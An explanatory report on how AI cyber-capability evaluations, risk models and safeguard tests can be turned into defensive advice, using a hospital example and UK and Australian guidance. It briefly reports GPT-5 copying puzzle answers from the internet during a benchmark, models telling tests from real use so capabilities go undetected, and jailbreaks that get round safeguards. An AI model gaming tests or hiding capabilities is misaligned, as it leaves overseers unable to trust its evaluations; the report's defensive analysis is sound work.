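# Turning dangerous capability evaluation results into guidance for defenders

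## What capability tests measure and what defenders need

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how much an AI model could help cause serious harm if misused. AI companies and government institutes run these tests mostly on cyberattacks and biological weapons, often before a model is released. The results also matter to defenders, meaning anyone who must prevent, detect or limit the harm, such as security teams, software makers, DNA synthesis companies, regulators and health agencies. Defenders need guidance on what to do, but test results seldom come in that form.

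Reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, is one skill where test results leave out what defenders need. For Vals AI's *SRE Bench*, a testing company wrote 19 programs averaging nearly 17,000 lines of code, in areas that include firmware and malware, and added more than ten kinds of protection against analysis. A model that does well has a skill attackers can use, since someone who can read a medical device's firmware may find a flaw in it. Suppose a hospital's head of security sees a high score. She has a firewall to configure, a small team watching alerts, and money for one new product. She cannot work out from the score which of her devices are at risk, whether criminals would bother with firmware when a stolen password gets them in, or what a firmware attack would look like in her logs.

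### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a set of knowledge questions, often multiple-choice, on topics such as network protocols, cryptography and malware behaviour. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats these tests as a measure of the depth and breadth of a model's knowledge. They are easy to repeat and to compare across models, but they become less useful over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons: the questions leak into training data, or every new model scores so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

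A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle, which the model solves by finding a hidden string. A solved puzzle is evidence that the model can carry out a technical step, such as exploiting a flaw in a web application, when someone has told it exactly what to look for. But people publish solutions to old puzzles, so a solve rate mixes skill with recall, as *Reveree* (2026) points out. Some models also look up the answer. NIST, the US standards institute, found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used a solution from the internet on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles. The score also depends on the software around the model. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compared several benchmarks and found in each that adding an agent harness, the software that lets a model run tools and act on the results, made more difference than moving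 to the next generation of model.

Cyber ranges come closer to a real intrusion. A range is a simulated computer network in which a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack, so it tests planning and recovery from mistakes as well as single skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its own ranges, and acknowledged earlier in 2026 that they lacked active defenders and defensive tools and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. That is a problem for the hospital, whose team most wants to know which of the model's actions its monitoring would have caught.

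Uplift studies measure how much better or faster people perform a task with a model than without it. Researchers give some participants the model and others only a search engine or existing tools, then compare the groups. The results depend heavily on the task. In biology, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, but that a trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing multistage laboratory work.

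In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand and follow up on whatever looks worrying. They can find behaviour that no fixed test was designed to detect. But their findings depend on who they are and what they thought to try, so exercises are hard to compare.

### Who runs the tests, and for what decisions

AI laboratories test their own models, commonly at three points: before they add safeguards, after they add them, and close to release. AISI has also tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, which is part of NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until at least July 2026. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).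 Contractors supply much of the testing infrastructure. One contractor, Irregular, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

Most of this work informs decisions about the model itself. The large developers have published frameworks with thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum finds that the cyber thresholds cluster around two events: a model significantly helps people with little expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, or it carries out an attack from start to finish on its own. Crossing a threshold triggers more scrutiny, more safeguards or limits on release. The Forum gives two examples of what a developer might do after matching threats to test results, both of them changes to an AI product: refusing certain questions about vulnerabilities and monitoring certain outputs more closely. Test results have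 led to similar decisions in biology, where Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes one way to turn test results into a capability level. The tester sorts tasks by difficulty, has the model attempt each one several times, and plots the success rate at each difficulty. The curve normally falls from near 100% on easy tasks to near zero on the hardest. The tester then picks a cut-off, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to that cut-off.

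A single number of this kind helps a release committee, but the choice of cut-off hides from defenders how much an attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts. If an attacker can retry freely and each attempt is independent, a 10% chance per attempt becomes a 65% chance over ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the third failure raises an alarm and the security team shuts the attacker out, the chance stays at 27%. The difference comes entirely from the defender's network, which the test did not include. Irregular itself holds that a capability level means little without a threat model, an account of who might attack and how. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails does not pose the threat of a fully autonomous attack on a large corporate network, but one that also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines could.

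Government results often compare one model with another. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it on the same scale as American models. Every 400 points on that scale multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so 400 more points would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 91%. NIST gave K3's score a wider margin of error because it was based on 41 tasks, all in exploit development. An official tracking the gap between American and Chinese models can use such a score, but a hospital can do very little with it.

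### What defenders work with

Guidance comes in several forms, and each needs a different kind of detail before anyone can act on it.

| Form of guidance | Who acts on it | What it has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Managers and security teams | A priority, and a reason to put it ahead of others |
| Detection rule (a machine-readable pattern that raises an alert when it matches recorded activity) | Staff who monitor a network | The exact activity to match, and where the logs record it |
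| Patch or patch priority | Software makers, then their customers | The product, the version and the flaw |
| Control (a required safeguard, such as a second login step) | Organisations and their regulators | Which systems it covers, and who pays |
| Screening list | DNA synthesis companies | Which orders or customers need a closer look |

*Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urges organisations to get ready for a surge of software fixes. Advice like this can be based on a general trend in test results, but a detection rule must be more specific because a computer has to match it against a log line by line.

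To reach that level of detail, defenders break an intrusion into an attack chain, the sequence of stages from studying the target to achieving the attacker's aim. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) uses seven stages. The attacker gathers information about the target, gains initial access, establishes a stable foothold, obtains credentials, raises their privileges, moves to other machines, and finally reaches the objective, typically control of the whole network. Blocking any one stage may stop the attack, so it matters which stages a model makes easier.

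ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, is more detailed. It lists attackers' aims, which it calls tactics, and their methods, which it calls techniques, and gives each an identifier. Technique T1078, "Valid Accounts", is the use of a real user's login details. It requires no clever hacking, and AI models use it too. In the summer of 2026, models from four large developers reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

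The hospital can use T1078 to choose a detection rule and a control. Suppose a nurse's account has only ever logged in from computers on the ward, and then it logs in from an unfamiliar device abroad. A detection rule can raise an alert whenever an account logs in from a device and a country that are both new to it. The rule will also flag some doctors who log in while on holiday, so someone has to decide how many false alarms the team can handle. The matching control is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity and makes a stolen password much less useful.

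Indicators of compromise are even more specific. They are traces of a particular intrusion, such as the internet address behind that login or the digital fingerprint of a file the intruder left. The hospital can block the address within minutes, but the intruder can switch to another almost as fast. Information about a technique stays useful for longer, because an intruder who gives up the technique has to learn a different way to work. Capability tests produce few useful indicators, since the addresses and files in a simulated network exist nowhere else. But the tests can produce a record of which techniques the model used and in what order, if the testers kept and labelled the logs.

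### The questions a translation must answer

CSIS proposes that a test should report the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources that actor already has, and the bottleneck the model weakens. The report would also cover the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, the barriers that remain, and whether the same capability could help the defence. This covers most of what a defender needs to know about the threat, but not what to do next or how to check whether it worked. Translating a test result into usable guidance requires settling six points: which attacker, which step, which target, how soon, which action, and how someone will check the result.

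The attacker comes first because uplift depends on how capable the attacker already is. In the tests behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, an AI agent carried out complex attack tasks from prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. A hospital that had worried only about skilled gangs therefore has reason to consider novices too. Highly skilled, well-resourced groups get less attention, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that company thresholds generally leave them out. Assumptions about motives probably need less revision, since NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

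Identifying the step means finding the bottleneck, a stage that takes an attacker so much time, money or skill that making it easier changes the threat. Google DeepMind has built a framework around that idea, but there is little evidence about individual steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) aims to pair each factor in an attack with the most relevant test, such as a coding benchmark for writing malware. For its initial results, however, it used one of two general benchmarks for every factor. One consisted of 40 real software flaws, and success at finding or exploiting those is poor evidence of other skills, such as deceiving an employee.

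Success against a weakly defended network poorly predicts success against a well-defended one. A hospital usually has both strong and weak defenses, because its office laptops are well maintained but its scanners run old software that nobody may update without the manufacturer's approval. Company thresholds often refer to "hardened" targets or to best practice, but the Forum found limited agreement on what best practice is.

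How soon defenders need to act depends on how fast models improve and who can get them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. If the doubling continued at that rate, models could handle tasks nearly six times as long by the end of a year-long security project as at its start, though AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a forecast. Access widens when developers release comparable models with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. In 2025, such models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months on AISI's internal tests, and AISI's later measurements found a smaller gap.

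A named person must have the authority and money to take the action, as with "Require a second login step for all remote access by March." A tester can check that step easily by logging in with a planted password and seeing whether the second step blocks the attempt and whether anyone notices. Checking whether the hospital is safer overall is much harder. AI also helps defenders, and RAND points out that tests of attack alone don't measure that help.

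### Strengths last longer than weaknesses

When a model succeeds at a step in a sound test, defenders have a reason to strengthen the defence at that step. The testers may have switched off the safeguards, so the public may not be able to do the same with the model today, but the model has the skill and later models probably will too. Defenders can conclude much less from a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest cyber range, but its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

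Models sometimes fail tests of capabilities they have. Testers limit how much text a model may process on each task, and AISI and Irregular found that recent models can productively use limits 10 to 50 times larger. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

In the benchmarks that *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* reviewed, models did worse at reverse-engineering programs with deliberately scrambled code. Scrambling firmware may delay AI-assisted attackers by some months, but a maker of hospital equipment could mistake that delay for lasting protection and put off fixing the underlying flaws. Scrambling makes sense as a stopgap if the maker fixes the flaws in the meantime and tests the scrambled firmware again whenever a stronger model appears.

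## Ranking defences from test scores

A hospital that can afford only one new product needs its possible defences ranked, and a test score does not rank them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to turn scores into a ranking, starting from attackers' costs. Some stages of an attack have always been slow or expensive. Finding a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about, can take an expert months, and that expense has limited the most complex attacks to well-funded groups. If a model does most of the work in a day, many more groups can afford the attack. Cutting a ten-minute job to one minute changes much less, unless the attacker has to repeat the job thousands of times. The team therefore argues that AI matters mainly by cutting the cost of the expensive stages,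 and that defenders should identify those stages.

### From attack records to a cost score

The framework begins with a "basket" of representative attacks. The idea comes from the measurement of inflation, where statisticians price the same basket of goods year after year. Google's threat intelligence staff had recorded more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and the team combined these with records of real breaches. It kept the types of attack that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Seven remained:

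- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a website or network with traffic until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

SaferAI, a research organisation, later used this list as a starting point for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but objected that some entries describe only one step of an attack. A phishing email may lead to ransomware, fraud or espionage, and a hospital would want different defences against each.

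For the bottleneck analysis, Rodriguez and colleagues used an attack chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which has a separate stage, weaponisation, for the attacker's preparations. They chose 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, and recruited ten offensive security experts from Google. Each expert estimated how many working days and how much money a Google security professional of middling skill would need to repeat each stage of two of the attacks without AI. The team converted the working time to money at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

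| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious code or message) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing or encrypting data) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control (communicating with compromised machines) | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

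These averages can depend heavily on a single case. The estimated cost of actions on objectives averages $525,000, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. The averages also assume that the attacker is a Google professional, and a stage that takes such a person an afternoon may stop a novice altogether. The two most expensive stages happen largely on the attacker's own computers, where a hospital can't interfere directly. It can only make the preparations less useful, for example by patching quickly so that the attacker has to find another flaw.

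For each bottleneck, the framework then calls for tests of how much a model reduces the resources an attacker needs. Testers can record how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the prompts require, and how easily it repeats the task on new targets. The last step combines these measurements into a cost differential score, which is higher when the model greatly reduces the resources needed.

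Rodriguez and colleagues published a heat map of possible savings but no numerical score. A score would have to reflect each stage's share of the total cost of an attack. Going by the survey averages, a model that halves the cost of weaponisation makes the average attack 18% cheaper, while one that halves the cost of installation saves 1.6%. The ranking would also need updating as models improve. If weaponisation became free, reconnaissance would rise from 19% of the total cost to about 30% of what remained, and the old ranking would understate its importance.

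### What the 2025 trial could support

The team tried the framework on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks from Pattern Labs, a contractor now called Irregular. The model could issue up to 30 commands per task. It solved 11 tasks: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made small syntax errors or got stuck trying minor variations of an approach that had already failed.

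The model solved 40% of the tasks in operational security, which covers avoiding detection and hiding who is behind an attack. It solved 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6.25% in exploiting software flaws. The team concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mostly helped them work faster and on a larger scale.

The team based its defensive advice on the high score for operational security. It linked that skill to installation and to command and control, the stages in which an intruder settles in and communicates without being noticed, and suggested that defenders look for gaps there. It also suggested using the results in adversary emulation, a security test that copies the known methods of a particular kind of attacker, and measuring how much a defence raises the cost of an AI-enabled attack. The advice gives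 the hospital a reason to look harder for intruders who are already inside. But it doesn't recommend particular controls, so the hospital still has to decide what to buy.

The evidence behind that advice was thin. The percentages fit the totals exactly if the 50 tasks divide into 15 on operational security, 10 on malware, 9 on reconnaissance and 16 on exploitation. In that case, the 40% means six solved tasks and the 6.25% means one, so a second success would have doubled the exploitation score. With samples this small, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 16% to 68% for operational security and from almost zero to 30% for exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues also suspected that the model did better on operational security partly because those tasks needed fewer long runs of perfect syntax, so the difference in scores may reflect the tasks as much as the threat.

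The advice also fits poorly with the team's own cost argument. Installation and command and control were the two cheapest stages in the expert survey, together making up less than 10% of the average cost of an attack, so a model that made both free would barely reduce it. There may still be other good reasons to watch those stages, since an intruder who stays hidden for longer can do more damage.

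The low exploitation score soon stopped reflecting what AI could do. On Cybench, the best scores rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to more than half for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025, according to SaferAI's figures. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of cybersecurity concerns (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Newer models have since solved AISI's hardest cyber range. None of this evidence comes from rerunning DeepMind's 50 tasks, so it doesn't update the 6.25% figure. But a hospital that had taken that figure as a reason to patch slowly would have been badly wrong within about a year. Rodriguez and colleagues had called for repeated testing as models improved.

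### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Besides cost, a defender such as the hospital wants to know how likely an attack is to succeed and how much a given control would reduce that chance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed frameworks connecting AI capabilities to security outcomes among the work the field needed. Most attempts at such frameworks so far multiply probabilities along the attack chain.

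A hypothetical ransomware attack on a hospital has four steps. The attacker gets a malicious email into someone's inbox (probability 0.9), gains control of that person's computer (0.2), reaches the server that holds patient records (0.5), and encrypts the records before anyone intervenes (0.6). All four steps have to work, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 5.4%. If AI helps the attacker write better malicious code and raises the second probability to 0.6, the attack's chance of success triples to 16.2%. If the hospital then divides its network into sections, which halves the third probability to 0.25, that chance falls to 8.1%.

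Over 20 independent attempts, each succeeding with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰.

| Situation | One attempt | At least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.4% | 67% |
| With AI | 16.2% | 97% |
| With AI, after the hospital divides its network | 8.1% | 82% |

A control that halves the risk of each attempt removes much less than half of the risk over a year of repeated attempts. Even with this control, the hospital is more exposed than it was before AI.

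Because the hospital's risk is the product of the four steps' probabilities, halving any one of them halves the risk, even though AI changed only the second. A capability test can therefore identify the step where AI helps the attacker, but that may not be where spending on defence would reduce the risk most. The second step deserves priority if a control could bring its probability back to 0.2, because that would cut the risk by two-thirds. If every available control only halves a step's probability, defenders have to rank the controls by cost, by how long they keep working, and by how many types of attack share the step.

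Suppose a new email filter costs the hospital $10,000 a year and halves attackers' success rate at the first step, but attackers learn to get round each year's version after six months. Because the filter works for only half of each year, it costs $20,000 per year of protection. Dividing the network costs $60,000 and lasts five years, or $12,000 a year. It also hinders intruders who came to steal records or spy and never sent an email. In this example, dividing the network ranks first, even though the capability test pointed to a different step.

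A control also has to cover every route through a step to have its full effect on that step. If an intruder has two independent ways to reach the records server, each of which works 30% of the time, at least one of them works 51% of the time. Halving the success rate of one route lowers the step's success rate only to 40.5%, and the benefit is even smaller if intruders notice and switch to the other route. A security team that credits the control with halving the step's success rate will rank it too high.

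### When attempts and steps are not independent

The 20-attempt figures assume that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts on the same hospital face the same network. Suppose the third step succeeds half the time because half of all hospitals have a flat network, where an intruder can always reach the server, and the other half have a well-divided one, where an intruder never can. With AI, the average chance of success per attempt is still 16.2%. But 20 attempts will almost certainly succeed against a flat network and never against a divided one, so the chance that at least one succeeds at a randomly chosen hospital is 50%, not 97%.

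This also changes the value of different controls. Suppose one control is an alarm that lets staff stop half of the intruders in any flat network, and another is a grant that pays for half of the flat networks to be divided properly. Each halves the average chance of a breach per attempt to 8.1%. Over 20 attempts, the alarm reduces the share of hospitals breached only from 50% to 49%, because persistent attackers eventually get past it, while the grant reduces it to 25%. When attackers can keep trying, fully protecting some hospitals can therefore prevent far more breaches than partly protecting all of them. The alarm would do better if staff shut the attacker out permanently after the first detection.

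Steps can depend on each other too. Suppose half of the attackers have a strong model and half have a weak one. The second and third steps succeed 90% and 80% of the time with the strong model, and 30% and 20% of the time with the weak one. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but the whole attack now succeeds 21% of the time instead of 16.2%. Attackers who get through the second step mostly have the strong model, so their chance at the third is 65%, not 50%. A tester who measures each skill on separate puzzles and multiplies the average scores will miss this dependence and underestimate the risk.

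### Expert estimates for whole attacks

SaferAI's risk model multiplies probabilities in a similar way, but its experts estimate the chance of success at each ATT&CK tactic given that the attacker has succeeded at the previous one, which solves part of the problem. In the example with strong and weak models, an expert who answered correctly would give 65% for the third step, and the product would be correct. The method works only if the expert pictures an attacker who has passed all the earlier steps, not just the previous one.

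The full model estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each success. SaferAI built nine versions, for attacks ranging from an amateur sending phishing emails to a leading state's spies stealing weapons designs. Each version specifies who is attacking. Zhang finds that AI developers often leave this implicit or describe it inconsistently, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

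One version covers gangs of about ten people who extort small and medium-sized companies by stealing and encrypting their data. Without AI, SaferAI's best estimates are 10 gangs, 200 attacks per gang each year, a 6.4% chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million of damage per success, or roughly $102 million a year. Some of these estimates depend on a long series of assumptions. To estimate the number of gangs, SaferAI started with about 700 ransomware affiliates and guessed what share work in groups of that size, attack companies of that size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through software flaws. Its plausible range is 1 to 40 gangs.

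The experts use test results when they estimate the same quantities again for attackers with AI. They see a task from a benchmark, assume that attackers have a model that can solve it and every easier task, and give a best guess with upper and lower limits. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them did this for the ransomware version, then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight versions, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of security specialist. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the estimates and multiplies them to produce a range for yearly damage.

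In seven of the nine versions, the AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The summary of results lists running malicious code, damaging data or systems, and getting in as the three tactics where AI helped most. A more detailed breakdown adds moving between machines and gaining higher privileges. SaferAI divides the increase among the tactics in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which AI multiplied each tactic's probability. If AI tripled one step's probability and doubled another's, their shares would be 61% and 39%. These shares measure where AI changed the attack, and the four-step example shows why the best place for defenders to spend may be elsewhere.

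The largest increase from current AI was in amateur phishing, where the attacker has a few days and at most $1,000. Such an attack has no very expensive stage for AI to make cheap. The simulated experts expected AI to help mainly by writing personalised emails and gathering information on targets. If they are right, the cost argument behind DeepMind's framework leaves out a large part of the problem, because cheap steps matter a great deal when attackers repeat them at scale. Because the experts were simulated, the result is a reason to be cautious about the argument but does not refute it.

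The errors are large enough to affect decisions. For the ransomware version with current AI, the simulated experts' estimates of yearly damage ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of roughly 200. For this version, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates sometimes implied an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates did.

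In two versions, current AI appeared to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the baseline's long upper tail. The general benchmarks were also a poor fit for some tasks. For example, SaferAI linked success in ransom negotiations to Cybench based on its cryptography puzzles.

The model also leaves out how defenders would respond to AI, so it cannot by itself show which response works best. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions but suggests they may still help set priorities. The ranking of tactics changed from one version to the next, so even using it to set priorities is optimistic. The model is more useful for finding where experts disagree. If two experts rank a control differently, they can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success at one step or the damage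 from a successful attack, and then look for evidence on that point.

### Bayesian networks for thresholds

A Bayesian network can represent how two of the steps depend on the attacker's model. It is a diagram in which each node is a variable with a probability for each of its possible states, and arrows show which variables influence which. In the earlier example, "attacker's model" would be a node with two states, strong and weak, with arrows running to the second and third steps. Given new evidence about one node, an algorithm updates the probabilities of the others. If the hospital finds an intruder who has already passed the second step, the chance that they have the strong model rises from 50% to 75%.

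SaferAI uses a simple network of this kind for its calculations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes larger ones to judge whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold. The inputs would include benchmark scores, red-team findings, threat intelligence (analysed information about attackers and their methods) and expert opinion. The output would be a probability for each level of risk, such as a 20% chance that the risk is intolerable, rather than a yes-or-no answer.

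The paper uses phishing as an example. In one experiment it cites, an automated system that researched its targets got 54% of them to click, about the same as human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. A result like that could inform a node for how well AI personalises messages, which would influence a node for how often attacks succeed.

Experts can fill gaps in the data, and the network can treat an opinion as a small sample. Suppose an expert thinks a hospital's email filter catches 80% of AI-written phishing, and the network counts this view as ten messages, eight of them caught. A test then shows the filter catching 20 of 40 messages. The combined total is 28 out of 50, so the estimate falls to 56%. The result depends on how much weight the expert's view gets. If it had counted as 100 messages, the estimate would still be 71%, and the hospital might see no need for a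 better filter.

The most useful output for defenders is a sensitivity analysis, which varies one node at a time and records how much the final risk changes. Halving any step's chance of success had the same effect in the four-step chain, but in a network a single control can affect several steps. If a second login check halves both the chance of taking over the employee's computer and the chance of reaching the records server, the attack's success rate falls from 16.2% to about 4%. Such a control would rank well above one that affects a single step, provided the arrows in the diagram are right.

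Nobody has a set of known intolerable outcomes to check the diagram against. *Toward Risk Thresholds* suggests comparing a network with established attack chains, red-team results and new incidents as they occur. It also warns that security companies' reports may exaggerate the threats their products address, so a network built from those reports could rank those products highly. Analysts also have to revise the diagram itself as attackers change their methods. For example, a network with no node for voice cloning could still miss telephone fraud after years of new phishing data.

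### Adding a developer's safeguards to the calculation

SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of the AI model. But a developer that hosts its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and ban accounts. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues worked with AISI on a way to turn tests of those safeguards into an estimate of risk, described in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this method as one possible way to use test results in decisions about releasing a model.

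In the safeguard test, red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each person spends getting round the safeguards and how many requests the model fulfils. It grades each answer's helpfulness against that of an answer from an unprotected model. Account bans would interrupt the test, so the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time a separate team needed to get a new one.

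The result goes into what the authors call an uplift model. Threat experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), and how much time people are willing to spend, as a probability distribution *f*(*t*). They also estimate *p*(*t*), the chance of success after time *t*, both without AI and, with the help of capability tests, for an unprotected model. The yearly risk is

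*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

and the uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no AI. (The printed equation for the case without AI contains the curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.) Safeguards enter as lost time. If certain requests would take 30 days with an unprotected model and evading the safeguards takes another 60, the attacker needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success.

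Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that does $1 million of damage if it succeeds. Half of them give up after 30 days and half after 90. Without AI, their chances of success are 1% and 4%, so the expected damage is $2.5 million a year. An unprotected model raises the chances to 5% and 15%, and the expected damage to $10 million. Safeguards that take 60 days to evade leave the patient attackers only 30 days for useful work, so their chance drops to 5%. The others run out of time before they can use the model, so their chance returns to 1%. The expected damage falls to $3 million, and the model's uplift falls from $7.5 million to $0.5 million.

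The model assumes that safeguards matter only by slowing attackers down, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an AI model without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and suggest choosing values that err towards overstating the risk, although too much caution would produce false alarms.

One assumption is that attempts are independent. This fails when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for almost any request, because everyone's evasion time then falls at once. In a simulation of a sudden jailbreak with example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, which would leave time for a developer that can respond within one month. The method suits slow projects that need many requests. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm within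 days, the developer would probably respond too late.

Defences outside the AI company fit into the same equation. Better backups reduce the damage from each successful attack, and patched software makes attacks less likely to succeed, with or without AI. In the example, stronger safeguards could remove at most the remaining $0.5 million of uplift, while backups that halve the damage would take $1.5 million off the total. If attackers can download a comparable model and strip out its safeguards, the expected damage returns to $10 million and the difference grows, because the backups still halve the damage.

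## From government tests to national cyber advice

Most hospitals will never run calculations like these and rely instead on advice from national agencies. In April 2026, one test result informed that advice within days. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI published its own test of the model soon afterwards. By 15 April, two British ministers had cited the test in an open letter to businesses.

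### What AISI tested

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers single skills and whole attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

To test models on whole attacks, AISI used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven incomplete attempts therefore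 averaged about 18 steps.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference between the versions. The 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 65% for the older version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. But the newer version also completed a second range, with an industrial target, that the older one had failed to complete, which makes a real improvement more likely.

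The Last Ones, like AISI's other ranges at the time, had no defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. The result cannot show how much any particular defence would have helped.

### How the result became advice

AISI recommended installing security updates regularly, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping comprehensive logs. It also pointed readers to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. AISI normally leaves detailed guidance for businesses to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other bodies, and passes its findings to them.

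In the open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis asked business leaders to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting, obtain Cyber Essentials certification, follow NCSC advice and join NCSC's free Early Warning service. Ofcom, the communications regulator, then passed on the test result and the ministers' concerns to operators of essential services. In a separate piece, NCSC's chief executive urged organisations to raise their basic level of security, and NCSC followed with advice on preparing for a surge of patches.

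Australia began issuing advice before AISI had published anything. On 9 April the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, responded to Anthropic's announcement by telling organisations to cut unnecessary connections to the internet, divide their networks, adopt a "patch every day mentality" and use AI to look for flaws in their own software. On 30 April ASD published an update that drew on AISI's test. Between those dates, New Zealand's NCSC published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), which contains questions for senior leaders, such as how their organisation would cope if it had to patch more often, and a list of measures for technical staff.

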